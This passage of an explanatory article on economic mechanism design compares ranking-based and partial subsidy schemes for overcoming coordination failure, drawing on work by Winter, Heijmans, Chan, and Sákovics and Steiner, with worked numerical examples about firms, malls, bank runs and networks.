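| B and C | C gains 4 from B; B gains 2 from C | B wins by 2 |
| C and A | A gains 3 from C; C gains 2 from A | C wins by 1 |

Every order contradicts at least one result, and each contradiction costs the planner the margin of that match. She pays least if she contradicts the closest result and ranks the shops A, B, C. The payments are then 10, 5 and 4, a total of 19, compared with 20 for the order C, A, B and 21 for B, C, A. Bernstein and Winter note a close connection with the method Condorcet proposed in 1785 for ranking election candidates.

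They also found that lopsided relationships save the planner money. If two shops gain 4 from each other, she pays 10 and 6. If one gains 6 and the other 2, the total spillover is the same but she pays 10 and 4. This affects whom she should recruit and how she should rank them.

Evidence from American malls fits the theory. Bernstein and Winter cite work by Eric Gould and his co-authors, who found that anchor stores occupy more than 58 per cent of the leasable space on average but pay only 10 per cent of the rent. The same data, which cover over 2,500 stores, show no sign of rents that depend on which other stores come. But a landlord who did not fear coordination failure would also charge anchors less, because they attract customers, so the low rents do not show that landlords are guarding against the worst equilibrium.

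Size can matter too if the planner has no money until the project succeeds. In a model by Halac, Ilan Kremer and Winter, a firm raises capital from investors who could earn a safe return elsewhere. In Halac's example, the safe return is 10 per cent, one investor has 1 unit of capital, another has 2, and each unit invested adds one-third to the chance of success. If the larger investor ranks first, the firm has to promise her 15 per cent and the smaller one 10, at a cost of 0.4. If the smaller investor ranks first, he needs 30 per cent because the project has only a one-third chance of success with his capital alone, and the cost rises to 0.5. The firm therefore ranks the larger investor first, and she receives the higher rate of return.

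### How pessimistic the planner has to be

All of these schemes prepare for the worst equilibrium. Chan (2025), in *Weight-ranked divide-and-conquer contracts*, showed that for a large class of games, a planner should still use a ranking even if she has a less pessimistic theory of what people will do.

Chan's result uses the potential but allows each participant's gain from changing her action to equal the change in the potential multiplied by a weight specific to her. A payment of 1 raises the potential by 1 if the recipient's weight is 1, but by only 1/2 if it is 2, so the same payment raises the potential more when it goes to someone with a lower weight. Chan's scheme ranks the participants from lowest weight to highest, then calculates the payments by divide and conquer.

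The scheme is optimal under potential maximization, the rule that people play the outcome with the highest potential. It is also optimal under every more pessimistic rule, meaning any rule that predicts an outcome no better for the planner than potential maximization does, whatever payments she offers.

The four firms, which all have the same weight, show why. At x = 0, the potential is −16 when all invest and 0 when none do. A planner who relies on potential maximization must make up the difference, which takes 16 in payments. If she can tax Firm 4, the ranked scheme also costs 16, and it works whatever she believes. A more pessimistic planner can't manage with less, because no set of payments does better under her assumptions than under potential maximization. (If she can't tax Firm 4, the ranked scheme costs 18, and a planner who relies on potential maximization can do better.)

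The planner therefore doesn't have to decide which theory of equilibrium selection is right, as long as she is at least as pessimistic as potential maximization. She doesn't even have to assume that people will reach an equilibrium, since Chan's result covers beliefs that allow for miscoordination. The result does not extend to more optimistic selection rules in general. Chan constructed a two-person game in which the ranked scheme is suboptimal under every one of them.

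Suppose a network member's benefit from each contact who joins is her valuation of the network times that contact's importance. Chan's weight for her is then her valuation divided by her own importance, so the planner should start with important people who care little about the network. A member's number of contacts does not affect her rank, because every link benefits both people. For a public good, which people enjoy whether or not they contribute, only valuations affect the ranking. An employer who pays workers not to join a union, for example, would start with those who expect to gain least from it.

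The main condition is that suitable weights exist. In Bernstein and Winter's setting, the ratio between what two people gain from each other must equal the ratio of their weights. This excludes cycles like the one among shops A, B and C, and it excludes one-way spillovers, such as those from an anchor store that gains nothing from small shops.

Chan's other conditions apply when participants' actions may hinder each other. Whether two participants' actions help or hinder each other must not depend on what anyone else does. If A's and B's actions help each other, and B's and C's do too, then A's and C's must not hinder each other. Chan gives a three-person example that breaks this last condition, in which the ranked scheme can cost more than necessary.

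### When the best contract is hard to compute

For four identical firms, the planner can find the payments by subtraction. But ten shops with cyclic results can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways. The problem can become far harder if each participant chooses among many hidden actions.

Ezra, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Sources of Complexity in Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts*, studied a principal who sees only whether a project succeeds and promises each agent a share of the reward if it does. Each agent can take any combination of the actions available to him. The actions are complements, so each adds more to the chance of success when the agents take more of the others. Ezra and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no deterministic polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee the principal any fixed fraction of the best possible profit, however small, even with only two agents.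 P = NP would mean that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check.

The proof uses the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of the numbers on a list add up to a given target. Ezra and colleagues built contract problems in which the best profit is positive if the answer is yes and zero if it is no. An algorithm that guaranteed any fraction of the best profit would have to tell these cases apart, which would solve the subset-sum problem.

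This difficulty doesn't come from strategic uncertainty, because Ezra and colleagues assume that the agents play the equilibrium the principal prefers. For a given contract, she can find that equilibrium quickly by supposing that the agents take every action, letting each drop those that aren't worthwhile, and repeating this until nothing changes. The difficulty is that the number of contracts she may have to compare can grow faster than any polynomial in the number of actions. When only a few contracts are worth considering, another of their algorithms finds the best one exactly.

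The theorem therefore does not apply to the four firms, each of which makes one visible yes-or-no decision, and it does not address unique implementation. It is also a worst-case result, so typical cases may be easier. The theorem depends on efforts being complements. Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2025) showed in *Black-Box Lifting and Robustness Theorems for Multi-Agent Contracts* that when efforts are substitutes, a fast algorithm can find a contract whose every equilibrium gives the principal at least a fixed fraction of the best possible profit.

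### Inequality, jumps and long chains of reasoning

Ranking gives four identical firms profits of 12, 8, 4 and 2 solely because of their places in the order. The planner could draw the order by lot, which would give each firm an expected payment of 4.5. But she would have to announce the result before the firms decided whether to participate, and their profits would still be unequal. A government may find this inequality hard to defend to the firm that receives no payment.

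A planner can sometimes avoid the inequality. *Rank Uncertainty in Organizations* (Halac, Lipnowski and Rappoport, 2020) shows that it disappears from Winter's model when the offers are private. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) notes that equal treatment is possible if payments can depend on what others do. Winter shows that equal bonuses, of 2 each in the three-worker example, are also enough if workers can make joint plans, so that groups always change their actions together when that benefits all their members.

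Payments can also jump when the payoffs barely change. Winter's slides include three workers whose effort costs are 1, 1.00001 and 1.00002. The cheapest bonuses are 8, 4.00004 and 2.00004, with the highest going to the worker whose effort costs least. The firm pays the first worker about 6 more than the third, though reversing the order would raise the total by only 0.00012. If a new estimate reversed the order of their costs, the first worker's bonus would fall from 8 to about 2.

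A planner with rough estimates can ignore such small differences and choose the order on other grounds. She should be more careful about asking participants for the estimates, because in Bernstein and Winter's tournament, a shop that claims to gain little from its neighbours moves up the ranking and collects a larger payment.

The scheme's most serious weakness is how much reasoning it requires of the firms. Firm 4 invests without a subsidy because it expects Firm 3 to have worked out that Firm 2 has worked out that Firm 1 will accept its subsidy of 10. Allowing for occasional mistakes adds little to the cost. If each firm had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing to invest, the planner would need to add 0.2 to Firm 2's payment and 0.4 to Firm 3's, bringing the total subsidy to 18.6.

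An error in the planner's figures can do more damage. Suppose each investor adds 3.5, not 4, to each other firm's profit. Firm 2 would lose 0.5 by investing alongside Firm 1 alone, so it may stay out, and Firms 3 and 4 would then stay out too. Everyone investing is still an equilibrium, but in the worst equilibrium the planner pays 10 and only Firm 1 invests.

The cost of a scheme depends on how much reasoning the planner is willing to expect from the participants. *Costless Coordination through Public Contracting* (Yuan, 2025) shows that, in a team like Winter's, equal, public bonuses can achieve full effort and cost no more than would be needed without strategic uncertainty. This requires workers to repeatedly discard any option that is never better than another and sometimes worse, and to expect their colleagues to do the same.

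A planner who has less trust in the firms' reasoning about each other can pay more for a scheme that requires fewer steps of it. At x = 0, she could pay Firms 1 and 2 the full 10 each and Firms 3 and 4 only 2 each. This costs 24 instead of 18, but Firms 3 and 4 then only need to be sure that Firms 1 and 2 will accept subsidies that make investing worthwhile regardless of what any other firm does.

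## Calculating a partial subsidy for every participant

The planner can avoid ranking the firms by offering each the same subsidy, well below the 10 that would make investing safe. At x = 0, this subsidy is 4. Heijmans derives it from a global game, and the formula also covers participants whose costs and spillovers differ.

### The formula

The planner starts by choosing a critical state X, the value of x above which she wants everyone to invest. Participant i pays c_i to invest and gains w_i(n) when n others invest. With N participants, her subsidy is

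s_i = c_i − X − [w_i(0) + w_i(1) + … + w_i(N − 1)]/N.

Each participant's subsidy equals her cost, minus the critical state, minus her average spillover. The average gives equal weight to every possible number of other investors because a participant whose signal is exactly at the switching point considers each number equally likely.

For the four firms and X = 0, the average spillover is 6, so each firm receives a subsidy of 10 − 0 − 6 = 4, for a total of 16. If all four invest at x = 0, each earns 6, whereas under the ranking scheme they earn 12, 8, 4 and 2.

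Heijmans's main theorem is that, when errors are small, exactly one set of subsidies makes every participant invest at signals above X and stay out at signals below it. These subsidies approach the formula's values as the errors approach zero. If all values of x are equally likely beforehand and the errors are symmetric, the theorem holds for errors of any size.

The planner needs only two facts about each participant, her cost and her average spillover. The planner doesn't have to know how likely different values of x are or how the errors are distributed. How the spillovers rise with the number of other investors doesn't matter either, as long as the average is the same. A firm that gains 0, 0, 12 and 12 from 0, 1, 2 and 3 other investors gets the same subsidy of 4 as a firm with the same cost that gains 0, 4, 8 and 12, because both average 6.

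The subsidies also change smoothly, without the jumps of a ranking scheme. If one firm's cost rises from 10 to 10.01, its subsidy rises from 4 to 4.01.

Lowering X by 1 raises each subsidy by 1 and the total by 4. A planner with a fixed budget can start from the budget and calculate X. With 10 to spend, she can offer each firm 2.5, which lowers the critical state from 4 to 1.5. If X is above 4, the subsidy is negative, meaning a charge for investing, because the firms would already invest there without help.

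A target of X = 0 covers values of x above 0 but not 0 itself. When x is exactly 0, each firm is as likely to see a signal below 0 as above it, so some firms will probably not invest. A planner who expects x = 0 should therefore set the target a little below 0. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, a subsidy of 4.3 per firm, or 17.2 in total, moves the switching point to −0.3, and all four firms invest with a probability of about 99.5 per cent.

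### Why one set of payments fits each target

Suppose the planner has announced payments that may not be the right ones. When participants differ, the round-by-round elimination gives each her own upper bound, above which she certainly invests, and lower bound, below which she certainly stays out. Heijmans's proof first shows that these bounds coincide when the errors are small.

The participant with the widest gap between her bounds is indifferent at her upper bound if the others switch at their upper bounds, and at her lower bound if they switch at their lower ones. From her lower bound to her upper one, her estimate of x rises by the whole gap, while the others' bounds rise by no more than that, so she thinks the others are at least as likely to invest. If the gap were positive, investing would therefore be strictly better for her at the upper bound than at the lower one. Since she is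 indifferent at both, the widest gap must be zero, and every set of payments leads to only one set of switching points.

The planner starts from the switching points she wants and calculates the payments that produce them, which is easier than going from payments to switching points. Before any subsidy, a participant's gain from investing at her switching point depends on her costs and spillovers and on where the others switch. Once the planner has fixed all the switching points, that gain is a known number. The subsidy adds to it and the sum must be zero, so the only subsidy that works is the same number with the opposite sign.

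If everyone switches at X, a participant with the signal X and the uniform belief expects a gain, before the subsidy, of X plus her average spillover minus her cost. Her subsidy is the negative of that gain, which is her cost minus her average spillover minus X. This calculation relies on signal errors being small, because a signal then confines x to a narrow range in which all values are about equally likely, whatever participants believed beforehand.

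Heijmans doesn't need to assume that the participants play an equilibrium, because equilibrium play follows from the elimination.

Heijmans also emphasises that only one set of payments implements each target, whereas in a ranking scheme a planner can overpay and still get the same result. This difference is partly a matter of definition. If the planner pays each of the four firms 5, they all still invest whenever x is above 0, but they also invest when x is between −1 and 0, so Heijmans counts this as implementing a different equilibrium.

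### How a payment to one firm affects the others

A subsidy of 4 has a large effect because it changes what each firm expects of the others. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 1, as in the earlier example, and the planner publicly offers 4 to Firm 1 and nothing to the rest. Without subsidies, all four firms switch at 4. If the others still switched at 4, Firm 1 would lower its switching point to about 3.0. But the others know the offer makes Firm 1 more likely to invest, so they invest at somewhat lower signals too, which in turn makes investing more attractive to Firm 1. The process ends with Firm 1 switching at about 2.4 and the three unsubsidized firms at about 3.2.

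Heijmans calls this the unraveling effect. When all four firms receive 4, every one of them sets it off:

| Round of responses | Switching point of all four firms |
|---|---|
| Before the subsidy | 4 |
| 1 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 2.3 |
| 3 | 1.8 |
| 4 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.1 |
| Limit | 0 |

In each round, every firm chooses its best switching point given where the others switched in the round before. The first row of responses shows the effect of a firm's own payment, which is about a quarter of the total movement. The rest comes from the firms' responses to one another, and this share is even larger when signals are more precise. If the standard deviation of the errors is 0.1, a firm lowers its switching point by only about 0.13 in the first round, because at any lower signal it would be almost certain to invest alone. The switching points still converge to 0, but over many more rounds.

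The feedback depends on the offers being public. If the planner paid each firm 4 in secret, and each thought the others were getting nothing and would still switch at 4, all four would stop at 3.0.

### Comparing the total with the ranking scheme

If the planner can tax the last firm, the ranking scheme at x = 0 pays the four firms 10, 6, 2 and −2. The partial scheme pays every firm the average of these amounts, which is 4. A firm that holds the uniform belief thinks it is equally likely to be the first, second, third or fourth to invest, so it needs the average of what firms in those positions need.

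The potential shows how the two schemes reach the same total by different routes:

| Firms investing | No subsidy | 4 to each firm | Ranking with a tax of 2 on Firm 4 | Ranking without a tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | −10 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −16 | −8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −18 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −16 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the ranking columns, firms join in ranked order. Equal subsidies and the ranking scheme with a tax both make up the 16 by which "all invest" falls short of "none invest", but with equal subsidies the value still dips when only some firms invest. The ranking scheme removes this dip, so the value never falls as a firm joins.

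If the planner can't tax Firm 4, the last step still rises by 2. Firm 4 would have invested with 2 less, but the planner can't use that money to pay Firm 1, so her bill is 18. The partial scheme avoids this problem because every firm weighs the favourable case, in which the other three invest, against the unfavourable ones before the planner pays it anything.

How much this saves depends on the target:

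| Critical state X | Investing dominant for every firm | Ranking without taxes | Ranking with taxes | Partial subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 48 | 24 | 24 | 24 |
| 0 | 40 | 18 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 32 | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 0 | 0 |

At X = −2, the last firm just breaks even when all invest, so there is nothing to tax and the schemes cost the same. As X rises, the lower-ranked firms make larger profits, which a planner can't use without taxes.

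In the November 2023 revision of *Unraveling Coordination Problems*, Heijmans added a comparison of costs for identical participants. The March 2024 version, *Equity and Efficiency*, identifies the equilibria a planner can implement and gives the unique subsidy scheme for each. It also constructs a scheme that treats participants equally and proves that its cost approaches that of the best discriminatory scheme as uncertainty about payoffs vanishes. Equal treatment therefore adds almost nothing to the planner's cost when a little uncertainty remains. Heijmans's University of Groningen staff page, *dr. R.J.R.K. (Roweno) Heijmans*, still lists this version.

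Heijmans and Suetens (2025), in *Comparing Subsidies to Solve Coordination Failure*, compare a ranking scheme with one based on risk dominance. The two schemes cost the same in total and differ only in how they divide the money, which makes them convenient to compare in an experiment.

### When the firms know the payoffs exactly

The main objection to the partial scheme is that it doesn't remove the bad equilibrium when x is common knowledge. With a subsidy of 4 each, a lone investor still loses 6 at x = 0, and "none invest" remains an equilibrium for every x up to 6. The scheme therefore fails the test that Segal and Winter apply to their contracts.

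The subsidy makes the good equilibrium easier to reach, because a firm now needs to be only 50 per cent confident that each of the others will invest, down from five-sixths. But a firm that puts the probability at 40 per cent will stay out, and if the payoffs are common knowledge, the scheme doesn't make that belief unreasonable. The guarantee that firms will invest comes entirely from the theory of equilibrium selection. Heijmans presents his result as a counterpoint to the finding that a planner must make investing dominant for at least one participant. It would be more accurate to say that he replaces that finding's assumption about beliefs with one under which a smaller payment is enough.

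The theory also requires firms to believe that x could be high enough for even a lone investor to profit, which means above 6 with a subsidy of 4. If everybody knew that x could never exceed 6, there would still be an equilibrium in which no firm invests, whatever its signal. The subsidy makes this requirement a little easier to meet, because without it firms would have to believe that x could exceed 10.

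The planner's offer must not reveal what she knows, so Heijmans has her commit to it before x is determined. He cites George-Marios Angeletos, Christian Hellwig and Alessandro Pavan, who showed that the information in a later offer can bring back multiple equilibria.

For the four firms at x = 0, a planner who distrusts the selection theory can use ranking without a tax. This costs 18, only 2 more than equal subsidies, and guarantees that "all invest" is the only equilibrium even if the firms know x exactly. But she has to accept unequal profits and rely on the lower-ranked firms to follow the chain of reasoning. At X = 4 the same guarantee costs 8 instead of nothing, and the case for relying on the selection theory is stronger.

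The schemes also differ in who bears the loss when they fail. If all four firms ignore an offer of 4 each, the planner pays nothing and can try something else. If only one firm responds, she pays 4 and that firm loses 6. If only the first firm responds under a ranking scheme, that firm breaks even and the planner pays 10.

### Unlike spillovers and minimum numbers

When it matters which others invest, as in a mall, Heijmans extends the formula by averaging twice. For each n from 0 to N − 1, the planner averages the participant's spillover over all possible groups of n other investors. She then averages these figures over n and subtracts the result from the participant's cost, as before. Groups of the same size get equal weight because a participant at the common switching point has no reason to expect one rather than another.

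When spillovers simply add up, the calculation is short. Each other participant invests in half of the cases, so the average spillover is half of what the participant would gain if everyone else invested. Shops A, B and C, whose gains from one another produced a cycle in Bernstein and Winter's tournament, each need 10 to open alone. With X = 0, the payments are as follows:

| Shop | Gain if both others open | Partial subsidy | Payment in the cheapest ranking |
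|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| B | 7 | 6.5 | 5 |
| C | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| Total | 18 | 21 | 19 |

The partial scheme now costs 2 more than the best ranking, even though no shop pays a tax. The planner spends the extra 2 to make all three shops switch at the same signal. The scheme's total of 21 is the average cost over all six possible orders of the shops, so she gives up what she could save by choosing a cheaper order. When firms are identical, every order costs the same and she gives up nothing. The cost advantage of equal subsidies in the four-firm example therefore doesn't extend to every mixture of participants.

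A participant's subsidy depends on what she gains from the others but not on what they gain from her. B's opening is worth 6 to the other two shops and A's is worth 7, but neither figure affects the shop's own subsidy. A participant who gains little from the others receives a larger subsidy but may still earn less. If one of the four firms gained only 2 from each of the other investors, its average spillover would be 3 and its subsidy 7. With all four investing at x = 0, it would earn 6 + 7 − 10 = 3, half as much as each of the others.

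A different kind of spillover arises when a project needs a minimum number of investors. Suppose investing costs each of four firms 10 and returns 16 if at least three of them invest. A firm that invests gets back nothing if none or one of the others invests, and 16 if two or three do. The average over these four cases is 8, so with X = 0 the subsidy is 2 each, or 8 in total. A ranking scheme without taxes costs 20. It has to pay each of the first two firms the full 10, because two investors aren't enough for the project to succeed.

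Heijmans has a separate formula for this case, but as printed it counts too few of the successful outcomes. If two investors each face a cost of 10 and a benefit of 12, and their project needs both of them, the formula gives a subsidy of 10 each, the whole cost. His introductory example of the same situation correctly gives the cost less half the benefit, which is 4 each and 8 in total. This is also the amount that makes "both invest" risk-dominant.

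### Different targets for different groups

A planner may want some participants to invest in conditions where others should stay out. Heijmans shows how to do this with two critical states, a lower one for the first group and a higher one for the second.

Suppose the planner wants Firms 1 and 2 to invest whenever x is above −1, and Firms 3 and 4 only when x is above 0. If the signal errors are small, a firm with a signal of −1 knows that no other firm has a signal as high as 0. So Firm 1 knows at that signal that Firms 3 and 4 will stay out, and is unsure only about Firm 2. Its average spillover is (0 + 4)/2 = 2, and its subsidy is 10 + 1 − 2 = 9. Firm 3, with a signal of 0, knows that Firms 1 and 2 will invest and is unsure only about Firm 4. Its average spillover is (8 + 12)/2 = 10, so it needs no subsidy.

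The planner pays the two firms in the first group 9 each and the two in the second group nothing. If she had wanted all four to invest above −1, she would have paid them 5 each, so the first group costs more per firm when it has to invest without the second.

Heijmans's proof allows any number of groups, as long as their critical states are further apart than the errors can span. If each firm is its own group, a firm at its critical state knows exactly which others will invest, so it doesn't need to average over the possibilities. As the errors shrink, the planner can bring the four critical states close to 0, and the payments approach those of the ranking scheme, which are 10, 6, 2 and −2. Ranking and equal subsidies are thus the extremes of a single family of schemes. With two groups of two and both critical states close to 0, the payments are about 8, 8, 0 and 0, which also add up to 16.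 Only one set of payments makes all the firms switch at exactly the same signal, but others can come very close to that result.

### Rewards paid only if the project succeeds

In a team like Winter's, a worker's effort is worth the bonus multiplied by the amount it adds to the chance of success. Heijmans applies the uniform belief to that amount. If c is the cost of effort and q(n) is the chance of success when n people work, the bonus is

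v = (c − X)/q̄, where q̄ = [q(N) − q(0)]/N.

Here q̄ is the average amount that each additional worker adds to the chance of success. The formula is simple because these gains add up to q(N) − q(0), regardless of their individual sizes. The elimination argument still requires effort to be complementary, meaning that each additional worker adds at least as much as the one before.

In the earlier example with three workers, the chance of success rises from 1/8 when nobody works to 1 when all three do, so the average gain per worker is 7/24. With c = 1 and X = 0, each worker gets a bonus of 24/7, or about 3.43. The three bonuses total about 10.29, compared with 14 for the ranked bonuses of 8, 4 and 2.

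Heijmans remarks that his bonus is exactly the average of the bonuses a worker would need at each rank. That is true of direct subsidies but not of these bonuses. The average of 8, 4 and 2 is 4.67, while the correct bonus is 3.43. The employer finds the correct bonus by averaging what each successive worker adds to the chance of success (1/8, 1/4 and 1/2) and then dividing the cost by that average. Dividing the cost by each contribution before averaging gives too much weight to the rank at which effort achieves least. An employer who offered each worker 4.67 would pay 14 in total, as much as in the ranking scheme, and would move the switching point to about −0.36 instead of 0.

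The two calculations agree only when every additional worker adds the same amount to the chance of success. With three workers and the same starting and finishing chances, each would have to add 7/24, and a worker at any rank would need a bonus of 3.43. A worker's effort would then be worth the same to her whatever her colleagues did, so the team would have no coordination problem. Whenever there is a coordination problem, Heijmans's bonus is lower than the average of the ranked bonuses, so his scheme is cheaper than his remark implies.

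## Choosing whom to subsidize when participants differ

Heijmans's formula usually covers part of every participant's cost. Sákovics and Steiner, who also use a global game, instead recommend paying some groups in full before paying others anything. Their planner chooses the recipients by comparing how much a participant's investment contributes to a project with how much she gains if it succeeds.

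### A project that needs enough investors

In their model, a large population consists of several groups, and no individual is big enough to affect the outcome alone. A group has size m. Each member who invests pays a cost c and receives a benefit b > c if the project succeeds, or nothing if it fails. Anyone who doesn't invest gets 0. Each member also has a weight w, which measures how much her investment adds to the total and, unlike the spillover w(n), is a fixed number. Total investment is 1 when everyone invests.

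The project succeeds if total investment reaches 1 − θ, where the state θ measures how favourable conditions are. Everyone knows the costs, benefits and weights, but each participant sees θ only through a private signal with a small error. Members of each group invest if their signals are above that group's switching point. As the errors shrink, all the switching points approach a single critical state, θ*, so that everyone invests when θ is above θ* and nobody invests when it is below.

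### Why beliefs average out

In the four-firm game, a firm at its switching point thinks every number of other investors is equally likely. When groups differ, this is no longer true of each participant. In an example from an early draft by Sákovics and Steiner, the population is split into two equal groups, and every member has a weight of 1. The bold group invests at lower signals than the cautious group, and their switching points are further apart than any two participants' signals can be.

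As in Heijmans's scheme with two targets, participants at their group's switching point know what the other group will do and are unsure only about their own group. A member of the bold group at her switching point therefore thinks total investment is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1/2, while a member of the cautious group at hers thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 1/2 to 1. The bold member is more pessimistic than the cautious one, but the average of their beliefs is uniform from 0 to 1.

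Sákovics and Steiner prove that this average is uniform for any number of groups, whatever their payoffs, switching points or signal errors. They measure each participant's signal by its distance from her group's switching point, so that everyone follows the same rule and invests if the distance is positive. Now imagine a participant who knows that her distance is zero but has forgotten which group she belongs to. She can't tell how she ranks in the population, so she holds the uniform belief. A distance of zero doesn't reveal her group either, so her belief must also be the average of what members of each group believe at their switching points. (The average weights each group by its share of total investment, m × w.)

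The critical state follows in two steps. A participant at her switching point is indifferent, so if she puts the chance of success at p, then bp = c and p = c/b. Under the uniform belief, total investment reaches 1 − θ* with probability θ*. The weighted average of the groups' values of p must therefore equal θ*, which gives

θ* = the sum over all groups of m × w × c/b.

### The targeting rule

A subsidy of s to each investor in a group reduces her cost from c to c − s. It lowers the critical state by m × w × s/b, and the planner pays m × s if the group invests, so each unit of money lowers the critical state by w/b. To reach a target as cheaply as possible, the planner first subsidizes the group with the highest w/b, up to its full cost, then moves on to the next. At most one group receives only part of its cost.

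Suppose there are two groups of size 1/2, and every participant has a weight and a cost of 1. Success is worth 1.25 to each member of the low-benefit group and 2.5 to each member of the high-benefit group. Without a subsidy, the critical state is 0.5 × 1/1.25 + 0.5 × 1/2.5 = 0.6. The planner can lower it to 0.5 by paying each low-benefit participant 0.25, for a total of 0.125; each high-benefit participant 0.5, for a total of 0.25; or everyone one-sixth, for a total of 0.167.

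| Target for the critical state | Total cost, low-benefit group first | Total cost, equal payments | Total cost, high-benefit group first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.167 | 0.25 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.667 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Targeting matters less as the planner becomes more ambitious, because the most ambitious goal requires paying everyone's full cost. All these figures depend on the theory of equilibrium selection. At θ = 0.5, for example, a planner who prepares for the worst equilibrium would have to pay half of the population the full cost of 1, for a total of 0.5, because no investor gains anything until that half has invested.

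A subsidy of 0.25 adds the same amount to anyone's expected profit, but it lowers the confidence needed to take part more for people who benefit less from the project. A low-benefit participant needs to put the chance of success at 0.8 without the subsidy and at 0.6 with it. For a high-benefit participant, the figure falls only from 0.4 to 0.3. At a state of 0.5, participants' confidence at their switching points averages 0.5, whatever the planner does. Sákovics and Steiner therefore compare optimism to a resource in fixed supply. The planner has to reduce the average confidence that participants need from 0.6 to 0.5, and subsidizing the low-benefit group does this with the least money.

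The rule also correctly leaves high-benefit participants without a subsidy. They respond strongly when success becomes more likely, so the planner can influence them through the low-benefit group's investment.

If the planner can charge some investors, she can go further at no net cost. In the example, charging each high-benefit investor 1 and paying each low-benefit investor 1 lowers the critical state from 0.6 to 0.4.

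### What does not affect the ranking

A higher cost raises a group's critical state but doesn't change the effect of an extra unit of subsidy. The participants who are closest to investing anyway, those with a low c/b, are therefore not necessarily the cheapest to influence. In the example, they are the high-benefit group, and influencing them costs twice as much.

The size of a group doesn't matter either. Paying one unit to each member has a bigger effect in a larger group, but it costs more in the same proportion.

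Being better informed doesn't give a group more influence either, because the average belief is uniform however precise each group's signals are. This result depends on every participant being small. Corsetti and his co-authors showed that a single large trader can influence many small ones.

Bernardo Guimarães and Stephen Morris's model of currency attacks supports the emphasis on benefits. In the model, risk-averse speculators have a surprisingly large influence on whether the attack happens. Sákovics and Steiner point out that risk aversion makes a successful attack worth less to a speculator, so it has the same effect as a low benefit b.

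### Malls, bank runs and economic recovery

Department stores that anchor a mall meet both of the rule's criteria. Their customers also visit other shops, so the stores have a high weight. The stores also seem to gain little from the other shops, since their sales per square foot are similar in regional malls and in larger ones. The rent discounts that anchors receive therefore fit the rule, but they fit Bernstein and Winter's ranking equally well, so they are not evidence for one theory over the other.

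After the 2008 financial crisis, supporters of bailouts for American car makers argued that the rest of the economy depended on these companies. Sákovics and Steiner reply that this covers only half of the ratio. Car makers also depend heavily on the rest of the economy, which gives them a high b and makes them less suitable for subsidies. The rule favours industries that matter to others but whose own sales hold up in a slump.

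The same reasoning applies to a bank run, where "investing" means leaving money in the bank. During Argentina's crisis of 2001–2002, courts allowed some depositors with urgent needs to withdraw money from frozen accounts. Such exceptions help people once a run has started, but they make a run more likely. In Sákovics and Steiner's version, the regulator decides in advance which groups could withdraw. A depositor gets c from withdrawing now, or b from waiting if the bank survives. Allowing a group to withdraw raises the critical state, below which a run occurs, by m × c/b.

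With the figures from the example, letting either half of the depositors withdraw is worth 0.5 to them in a run. It raises the critical state by 0.2 for the high-benefit half and by 0.4 for the low-benefit half. The regulator should therefore let the patient depositors withdraw, since they benefit most from later repayment, and freeze the accounts of the impatient. The urgency of a depositor's need, c, doesn't affect the order, because it raises the value of an exception and the risk of a run in the same proportion. The Argentine courts did nearly the reverse of what the model recommends. But the model only adds up depositors' gains, and a court may reasonably give more weight to hardship.

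Deposit insurance leads to a different ranking. A depositor promised interest at rate r has a weight equal to her deposit and a benefit equal to the deposit plus interest, so w/b = 1/(1 + r), which on its own favours depositors with low rates. But insurance pays only if the bank fails, and a depositor with a high rate will stay even when she thinks failure is fairly likely, so she values the insurance more. Together, these effects mean that a small amount of insurance lowers the critical state in proportion to r/(1 + r)². This is 0.045 at an interest rate of 5 per cent and 0.083 at 10 per cent, so the planner should insure depositors with higher rates first, whatever the size of their deposits.

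A company can also use Sákovics and Steiner's ratio to decide which employees it should require to adopt a new communication technology first. Similarly, an exchange competing for traders should offer discounts to those who add a lot of liquidity but don't much need it themselves.

### Participants in a network

Everyone in Sákovics and Steiner's model responds to the same total, but a person choosing a messaging app may care only about a few friends. *Social Connectedness and Local Contagion* (Leister, Zenou and Zhou, 2022) studies a network in which someone who adopts a technology gets her own valuation of it, plus the state θ, plus a fixed amount for each contact who also adopts. Someone who doesn't adopt gets 0.

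They show that as signal errors vanish, the network divides into "coordination sets", groups of connected people who all switch at the same state. If two contacts are in the same set, the probabilities they assign to each other's adoption at their switching points add up to 1. If they are in different sets, the one who switches at the lower state is sure the other won't adopt, and the one who switches at the higher state is sure the other will.

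In one of their examples, four core members are all linked to one another, and each also has one contact outside the core. Suppose every link is worth 1 to each person and everyone's own valuation is 0. The core switches first, so its members expect no benefit from their links to outsiders. Adding up the four core members' conditions for indifference gives 4θ + 6 = 0, because the two probabilities on each of the six links in the core add up to 1. The core therefore switches at −1.5. Each outsider can count on her core contact, so she switches at −1.

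A subsidy of 0.1 to any one of the four core members lowers each core member's switching point by 0.025. It has no effect on the outsiders, who were already counting on the core. A subsidy of 0.1 to an outsider lowers her own switching point by 0.1 and affects nobody else. The reductions add up to 0.1 in both cases.

The total is the same because every link is worth as much to one person as to the other, so nobody has more influence than her own sensitivity would suggest. Having many contacts gives a person more influence but also makes her depend more on others. In a star-shaped network, where everyone else is linked only to one central person, a small subsidy to that person achieves no more than the same subsidy to anyone else. Chan's ranking ignores the number of contacts for a similar reason.

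A planner with a small budget therefore has to choose which coordination set to subsidize, not which individual. To maximize expected adoption, she should choose a set whose switching point lies where θ is most likely to fall. If high states are more likely than low ones, she pays the people who switch last. Leister and colleagues find that a planner who maximizes welfare may instead pay those who switch first.

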